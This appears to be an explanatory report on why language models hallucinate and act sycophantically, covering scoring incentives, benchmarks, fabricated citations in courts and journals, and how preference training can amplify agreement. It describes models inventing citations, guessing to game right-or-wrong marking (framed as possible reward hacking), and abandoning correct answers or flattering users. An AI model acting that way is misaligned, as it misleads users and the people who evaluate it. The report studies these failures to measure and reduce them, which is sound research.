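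A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a body of text, even though nobody can list them all. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species he saw only once, the chance that his next sighting is of a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many are missing altogether, so the errors can fall on other facts. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

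The full theorem subtracts three small terms, which depend on the number of possible wrong answers, the size of the training set and δ. With 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, the first two terms lower the 20% by about one percentage point.

Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. But the relationship does not explain invented references, one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so relatively few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The miscounted letters have a similar explanation. A model receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters awkward.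 DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them.

The theory doesn't settle what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala had no standard of truth other than the training documents. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer papers allow any division between valid statements and errors, but someone still has to choose the division.

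### How marking rewards guessing

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to how people score AI tests. Usually a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average, even if the chance of being right is only 1%. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

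They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and abstention 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so if a model is 60% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and it should abstain.

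| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a mistake about how much weight a lift can carry. Stating the threshold lets different assessors mark answers the same way, but choosing it is still a value judgement.

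The 2026 version includes an experiment on four leading models with a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. When the questions stated the marking rule, the precaution improved every model's score. (Where the rule gave no credit for abstaining, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.)

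The experiment shows that marking affects which methods look attractive to developers, but not that marking made the models guess in the first place. OpenAI's online summary of the theory, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced.

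However, Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and this did not happen. Another, more innocent explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions may supply citations because the user asked for them, whether or not it has real ones. Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

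The results complicate the two-step account. If gaps in the training text were the main cause of fake citations, base models should also produce many of them. In these models, most of the problem appeared after the base-model stage, though base models may offer fewer citations of any kind.

A firmer test would change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment, on abstention instead of citations. When given a moderate reward for "I don't know", models, particularly larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers to mathematics problems without a severe loss of performance. So incentives can change how often a model guesses, at least in mathematics. However, in a small test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), two older OpenAI models told to abstain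 when unsure declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any inconsistency between a computable model and a computable ground truth, where "computable" means that a program can work it out. The paper shows that no model can learn every computable function, so any model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver.

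Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. A simplified version numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

The reasoning is sound, but it relies on a "truth" constructed to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often they fail on questions people ask. As the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests, infinitely many failures can still be rare in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but people would rarely ask one.

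The proof also appears to count abstentions as hallucinations. If the correct answer is "Canberra", "I don't know" would count because it is inconsistent with that answer. Under the ordinary definition it does not count, because it makes no false claim about Australia. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) states the missing condition: a failure becomes a hallucination when the model still produces an answer.

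Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that such a system must be badly calibrated, so training on text alone would not tend to produce it, but developers could easily build it. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

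A search could supply the birthday missing from the training text. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the result of Xu and colleagues implies that a model can't eliminate hallucination by internal means alone, which leaves open the use of outside sources. But a model with a searchable database is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to the combination if it has to answer every question.

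Searches also go wrong. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. If a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess, so a system that looks things up also needs to be able to abstain.

Another proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, uses the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish running. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets this proof as saying that checking every statement exhaustively and in real time is impossible in practice. A cautious system could withhold whatever it had not managed to check.

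A system that abstains answers fewer questions, and one that answers none is useless. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but this does not prevent developers from bringing the rate of false statements close to zero. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable". That is a reasonable forecast for chatbots expected to help with almost anything, but the impossibility proofs do not establish it for systems that may decline to answer.

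### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a chatbot correctly states that Canberra is the capital of Australia but cites a book that does not exist. The citation is a false claim, so the answer contains a hallucination, which an assessor who checked only the capital would miss.

Citing a real book with the wrong year is a less clear case. Naboulsi counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. This distinction is useful because a reader can work around a wrong year but not a nonexistent book. Strictly, though, the wrong year is also a false statement presented as fact, so an assessor could count it as a hallucination and rate it as low severity.

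A correct guess is harder to classify. If a model has no information about a birthday and happens to pick the right date, the answer is true, so it is not a hallucination about the world. It would still be unfaithful if the user had asked for an answer based on a document that does not mention the date. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts any answer given when the model should have abstained, which would include the lucky guess. For a risk assessor, the guess did no harm this time, but the same behaviour will usually produce a wrong date. Asking the question several more times would probably reveal the guessing, because the dates would change.

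Disputed historical questions may have no reference answer. British troops and American militia exchanged fire at Lexington in 1775, and historians do not know who shot first. If a chatbot says flatly that the British did, an assessor can't mark the claim as false, but can object that the chatbot treated the question as settled when the evidence leaves it open. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and notes that AI tools often answer questions for which no credible ground truth exists. "Historians disagree" would be an accurate reply, but it might be marked wrong on a test that accepts only one answer.

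Other disputes are about interpretation, such as how far the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War. More evidence might not resolve them, and a one-sided answer could mislead readers even if every sentence in it was true. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators and testers have inherited a narrow view of hallucination, which favours what they can easily verify over meaning and influence. Under a broader view, the one-sided answer would count as hallucination, but assessors would have to agree on what a balanced account of the treaty is.

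## Measuring hallucination

Whoever runs a hallucination test chooses what to count in the numerator and the denominator of the hallucination rate, so two testers can report very different rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

### How a tester arrives at a rate

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know how often its chatbot makes things up. Its testers first choose the questions. Questions sampled from customers' real chats give a rate that applies to those customers, whereas questions that staff wrote to provoke errors will give a higher rate. The testers then establish the correct answer to each question, perhaps from the official leaflets, and decide what to do when two leaflets disagree.

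Testers also have to split long answers into claims. Suppose a chatbot writes that ibuprofen reduces inflammation, relieves pain, and is safe in late pregnancy. Only the third claim is false. The error rate is 33% if testers count claims and 100% if they count answers. When they count claims, padding a dangerous answer with harmless true statements lowers the error rate.

Next, a person or another model marks the claims, and markers make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers, and the marker catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 3% of the correct ones. In 1,000 answers, the marker flags 18 of the 20 wrong answers and about 29 of the 980 correct ones, so the testers report a rate of 4.7%. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%. As models improve, wrongly flagged answers make up a larger share of the reported rate.

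### Counting "I don't know"

The last decision is how to treat abstentions. Two invented models each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 |
| "I don't know" | 100 | 580 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 70% | 30% |
| Errors per question (wrong ÷ all questions) | 20% | 12% |
| Errors per attempted answer (wrong ÷ answers given) | 22.2% | 28.6% |
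| Wrong answers as a share of everything not correct | 66.7% | 17.1% |

Model A has higher accuracy and fewer errors per attempted answer. Model B has fewer errors per question, but only because it attempts fewer questions. If A answered just 420 questions, as B did, and kept its usual error rate, it would make about 93 errors to B's 120. The bottom row also favours B, with better reason, because B usually abstains when it doesn't have the right answer, while A usually gives a wrong one.

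Which row matters depends on what the customer does after the chatbot says "I don't know". If she asks a pharmacist, B's 580 abstentions cause only short delays. If she guesses, they may be worse than A's answers. Under the marking rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts points for errors, B overtakes A only when the penalty for an error exceeds five points, even though the rule seems suited to a cautious model like B. At that penalty both models score below zero, so a chatbot that answered nothing would score higher than either.

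### What the main tests measure

The simplest tests consist of short factual questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single undisputed answer that should not change over time. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI selected questions that its own models of the day tended to get wrong, so the error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. OpenAI also estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty, which matters much more when models get 95% right than when they get 40% right. Google researchers later published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions with duplicates and bad reference answers removed. If the model can search the web, both versions mainly test how well it searches.

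A second group of tests checks whether an answer is faithful to a document. In FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, the model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request about it. Judge models first check that the response deals with the request, since a model could otherwise do well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports the response. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard for document summaries. A specially trained classifier checks each summary for unsupported claims. Neither test would penalise a summary for repeating the misprinted dose of 200 mg from the earlier leaflet.

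AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, then reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Model A would score 50 and Model B 18. B would look far better on the company's "hallucination rate", which is calculated like the bottom row of the table. Deducting one point for an error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is reasonable for trivia questions but much too lenient for questions about drug doses.

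A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It may answer factual questions correctly and still add unsupported details to a summary, or summarise perfectly and make up answers about anything outside the document. The pharmacy chain should care most about the second group of tests for its leaflet chatbot, but it would learn even more by testing the chatbot on 500 of its own customers' questions.

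### Retesting old findings on new models

The most useful recent evidence on how models have changed comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). The two Stanford researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each effect and compared its level in September 2026 with the original. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

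Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened. The expired findings included one about fake references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented citations for the best current models as at or approaching zero.

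Other kinds of hallucination have declined less. Models still invent names of software packages and make things up about niche subjects, though less often than before. This fits the theory that base models err most on facts that rarely appear in their training text.

The three effects that grew were uneven random-number generation, praise that follows the user's preference, and model judges favouring their own output. Such favouritism could skew any hallucination test marked by a model, so FACTS Grounding uses judges from three companies. Praise that follows the user's preference is only one form of sycophancy. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when challenged.

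The word "expired" calls for some caution. It describes a trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in a particular model that people use. Widely cited findings are also likely to be the striking ones, which developers have had the most reason to fix. Someone who tested 50 obscure failures might find that more of them survive.

### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, the best-known count of hallucinations is Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on invented material, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a blog post by the company Vaquill.

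Charlotin's database includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is normally not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. The count therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention. Each decision also counts once, however many errors it involves. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lists ten invented authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. When challenged, the lawyers in that case submitted texts of the invented judgments, which ChatGPT had also written.

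*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a looser rule that includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. It reached 100 cases for the UK alone on 28 October 2026.

The total has grown, but less sharply than it seems, and the rate of new entries appears to have levelled off at about five a day by 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin added roughly 5.3 cases a day from then until mid-May 2026, and about 5.0 a day from mid-May to October. These rates are based on when he entered the cases, not when they were decided, and he may be adding older decisions as he finds them.

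The total is not a rate either, and it can't be converted into one because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI.

### Invented references in journals

Scientific papers are better for this purpose because researchers can count all the references, good and bad. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They matched 95.1% of the references by title in two large catalogues of academic work. They then used a model to help remove items that were not academic references and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

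Some real references will always fail such a search, for example because a catalogue misses an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the excess to AI. With this method they don't have to judge whether any particular reference is fake, but they also can't identify the fake ones.

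By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. It was 0.21% in bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 0.39% in arXiv, which holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computing. It was highest, at 1.91%, in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

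Most of these non-existent references were spread thinly across many papers. This suggests that they came from ordinary authors who accepted an AI's suggestions without checking all of them, more than from a few people submitting complete fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there after peer review.

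*The Non-Negotiables and the Non-Fixables* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a report written by Anthropic's model Claude, gives secondhand results from a separate audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 (0.36%) in early 2026, a tenfold rise in about two years.

Both studies found that hallucinated references have become more common, but they disagree on how common. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. Even a 2-point rise is one paper in 50, about nine times the audit's figure for 2025. The gap is probably due to how each study counted. The audit had to identify particular references as fabrications and separate them from formatting errors, which would leave out doubtful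 cases, while Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched title above the old baseline. The choice of method seems to change the answer nearly tenfold, even though this should be the easiest kind of hallucination to measure, since a reference either exists or doesn't.

### Why cases can rise while models improve

The laboratory results and the court and journal counts can both be right, because more use and less checking can outweigh a lower error rate, as with the chatbot's daily losses. If a model invents cases one-fifth as often, but lawyers write ten times as many court documents with AI and are twice as likely to leave an invented case unchecked, four times as many invented cases reach the courts.

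The figures are invented, but there is some evidence for several of the mechanisms, including that many people don't use the best models. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 cases involving US lawyers from Charlotin's database for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. She found that half of the identified tools were versions of ChatGPT, and that 90% of the firms were small or had a single lawyer. Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer, and she connects this with their dependence on free or cheap tools, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Her data end in October 2025, so they can't show what people use now.

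People also see AI answers without seeking them. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

The counts also lag behind model releases. A judge may rule on a document months after somebody wrote it, and a paper published in early 2026 probably contains text from 2025. The references that Zhao and colleagues checked stop in August 2025, a year before the newest models in the Stanford retest came out, so the counts provide little evidence about those models. If those models invent almost no references and people switch to them, the share of new papers with fabricated references should start to fall in 2027. If it keeps rising, either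 the retest prompts were too easy or most authors are using something else.

Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so part of the growth in court cases involving hallucinations must come from better detection, though nobody has measured how much.

### What reduces hallucination

The most common remedy is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question, but many errors remain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since, but the result is a good reason not to assume that connecting a tool to a legal database guarantees accurate answers.

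Errors can also carry over from one step to the next when an AI agent searches, draws a conclusion, uses a tool and then writes a report. If the search retrieves a false claim, the later steps can be logical and still produce a false report. Checking only the report may miss the error because the text is consistent. In *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, Mishra (2026) built a system that compares every stage with the retrieved evidence and checks for sudden shifts in meaning or confidence. It reduced the spread of errors by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for checking only the final output.

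Mishra's system detected 89.4% of the cascading errors and raised false alarms 5.3% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how common the errors are. If 20 out of 1,000 reports contain one, the system catches about 18 and wrongly flags about 52 of the other 980, so roughly three in four alarms are false. A law firm might accept that, but a company that produces 100,000 reports a day probably would not.

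The obvious remedy for hallucinated citations is to check that each one exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested an easier filter on 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, and reports that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when the filter kept only references on which at least three models agreed. The starting figure is much worse than any in the Stanford retest, which shows how much results can differ with the choice of models and prompts. The filter also discards genuine references that only one or two models cite. The remaining list will probably lean towards famous work, a bias that Zhao and colleagues found among the real references in papers that also contained hallucinated ones.

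Looking references up in a catalogue avoids this but creates false alarms of its own. Before turning to Google Scholar, Zhao and colleagues could not match 1.54% of references, which is more than the whole AI excess in three of their four archives. A journal that automatically rejected every unmatched reference would reject many real ones. A reference can also exist without supporting the sentence it follows. The seven misrepresented cases in *Mata* would have passed a check for existence.

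Developers can also train models to abstain. OpenAI's online summary of the theory by Kalai and colleagues compares two of the company's 2025 models, both now superseded, on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place the older model two percentage points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

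The improvement is smaller when measured per attempted answer, where the error rate fell from 76% to 54%. The newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered these deliberately difficult questions. The models also differ in other ways, so abstention training may not explain all of the change. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by declining questions it could have answered, as in the small test described earlier.

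### Most published tests describe old models

Hallucination rates in the scientific literature are usually for models that their developers have since replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 15.6 months. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

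Slow peer review is only part of the cause. Of the journal articles published after a successor model came out, 80.6% were already outdated when the journal received them. Preprints used newer models, with a median age of 218 days against 504.5 for journal articles. Much of Gabashvili's sample comes from reviews of medical studies, so the figures may not hold for every field. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 hand-picked records, found the same pattern, with medians of 56 days for preprints and 395 for journal articles. It also found three preprints, all posted on one day in July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, so even a recent paper may cover only old models.

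Gabashvili points out that a newer model does not make an old result false. The old model may still be in use, and the new one may have the same fault. But Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had vanished or shrunk considerably within 15 months of publication. A year after a typical paper appears, the model it studied is more than two years old.

The questions and the marking rule remain useful after the scores are out of date. Anyone can rerun them on a current model they have access to, provided that the original paper specifies the exact model and test method. Only seven of the 40 records in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* identified the model that precisely. The pharmacy chain should keep its own set of customer questions, mark the answers the same way each time, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

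## Sycophancy: what counts and why training produces it

Sycophancy is harder to define than hallucination because people disagree about how much agreement or praise is warranted, whereas a made-up drug dose is false no matter who asks for it.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and finds that researchers use the term "sycophancy" for very different behaviours. Some concern the user's position, such as agreeing with a false claim, and others concern the user as a person, such as praising her intelligence. A model can do either openly or indirectly, for instance by leaving out evidence against the user's view. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover open agreement with a factual error, which is the easiest case to check, and only one covers indirect flattery of a user's abilities.

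They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they often disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects got the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while showing deference through tone or by avoiding criticism scored 0.21, close to neutral. The averages are stable, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two companies that each hire one expert to label their chatbots' answers may therefore get quite different results.

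Measuring a different behaviour can even reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, a test based on disputing a model's factual answers, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT, a test based on personal advice, ranked it the least. Both results could be right, since the tests measure different behaviours.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler division, based on whether the model agrees with false claims, judgements or feelings. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy chain's chatbot that her new drug is safe with alcohol, that her doctor is incompetent, and that she is furious with him. The chatbot could side with her on all three. The drug's leaflet settles the claim about alcohol. Her judgement of the doctor can be well or badly supported, but the chatbot has heard only her side. Her anger is a feeling, so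 it is neither true nor false.

### Politeness, comfort and personalisation

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, suggest that an answer is sycophantic only if three conditions hold. The user must give a cue, such as stating a belief or inviting praise. The answer must shift towards that cue. And the shift must make the answer epistemically worse, for example less accurate, less complete or more certain than the evidence allows.

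A polite correction does not meet the second condition, because it is still a correction. Comfort often meets the first two but not the third. The chatbot can tell the customer that her anger is understandable without misleading her, but telling her that the doctor was negligent would mislead her. A chatbot that personalises its answers may explain a drug's dangerous interactions in simple words to a teenager and in technical terms to a nurse, but it should not leave out an interaction because the user would rather not hear about it.

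Personalisation and sycophancy are easy to confuse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so its grading model assesses the user's claim before the response. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

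*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) makes a different objection, that none of the tests it reviewed measures whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. It recommends a term such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers haven't asked them. This is a fair point about the word, but perception is a poor basis for managing the risk. Rehani, de Mello and colleagues (2026) report in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that people view the excitement in sycophantic answers favorably but not the obsequiousness, so a measure based only on complaints would miss the flattery that people enjoy.

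### How far should a model move?

A user who disagrees with a model may have information the model lacks, so ignoring her would also be a mistake. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, therefore count a model's support for a factual claim as sycophantic only if it follows the user's apparent stance further than any new evidence she has supplied justifies. Applying this definition requires deciding how much evidence her opinion itself provides.

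Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives an answer in simple cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model is 90% confident in A. The user says B. People like her are right about such questions 70% of the time, and she formed her opinion independently of whatever the model learned. The odds of A become:

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 3.9 to 1, or about 79%

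The model should become less confident but still answer A. In this set-up it should switch only if the user is right more than 90% of the time, because the model was itself 90% confident in A. If she says B three times without giving a reason, that is still only one piece of evidence. A model that counted it as three would lower its confidence in A to 41% and switch, giving up a probably correct answer just because the user repeated herself. "Are you sure?" is evidence against an answer only if people ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

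Real conversations rarely provide these numbers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as an ideal, not as a description of what models do. They argue that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives too much weight to the user's word. They took multiple-choice questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, could answer correctly, and added a sentence backing a wrong option. The models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than they followed the user. The models also followed the user more often than a neutral third party, although neither gave any support for the claim.

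In another version, the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer. They followed the user's false belief about as often as when the user would see it. This counts against the idea that they were adjusting their answers to please an audience. Approval may still have played a part in training, because a habit rewarded then could persist without an audience.

### From ratings to agreement

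The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with the people who rate answers during preference training. It goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which examined a public set of human ratings from Anthropic. The paper described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater preferred. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

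Later evidence makes this preference look weaker and less general. In three sets of ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to capture diverse values. It was often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters don't simply like flattery, though a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users could still learn to agree with users in general.

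The next step is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that reflects the ratings. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two scores determines how often raters should prefer one answer to the other:

share preferring agreement = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the difference in reward is about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, with one score for all agreeing answers and another for all corrections, the result is:

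odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × difference in reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time before training, it agrees 39% of the time after training at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. Training at a high β therefore turns a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, the same training at β = 5 cuts agreement to 5%.

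Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training.) Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and let *r* be its reward. For a given prompt, training increases agreement exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give,

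Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) > 0

This means that agreeing answers must have larger values of e^(β*r*) on average. With light training, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers is enough. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. Training cannot amplify agreement if the starting model never agrees with the false belief.

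They also tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of prompts.

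### What exists before preference training

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Studies from October and November 2026 that follow open models through training give preference learning a smaller role.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three models at each stage of training. The averages over the three models are:

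| Behaviour tested | Base model | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Excessive support in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came when developers trained the models on example conversations. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. After preference training, two of the three models went through a stage that rewarded answers a program could check, and one of them became much more agreeable about opinions during that stage. The opinion questions offer two options, so a model answering at random would agree about half the time.

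Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. The first is moving towards a claim that appears alongside the question. Every base model did this, and the base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Predicting text could plausibly teach this behaviour, since an answer that somebody has just asserted is a likely continuation. The second is dropping an answer after the user objects. When the objection gave no reason and named no alternative, the base models largely kept their answers, while every later version gave way more often.

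They also point out that counting changed answers can mislead about how much weight a model gives a user's claim. A model changes its answer only if the claim influences it enough to overcome its original answer's lead over the alternatives. Later training increases that lead, so a finished model may change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

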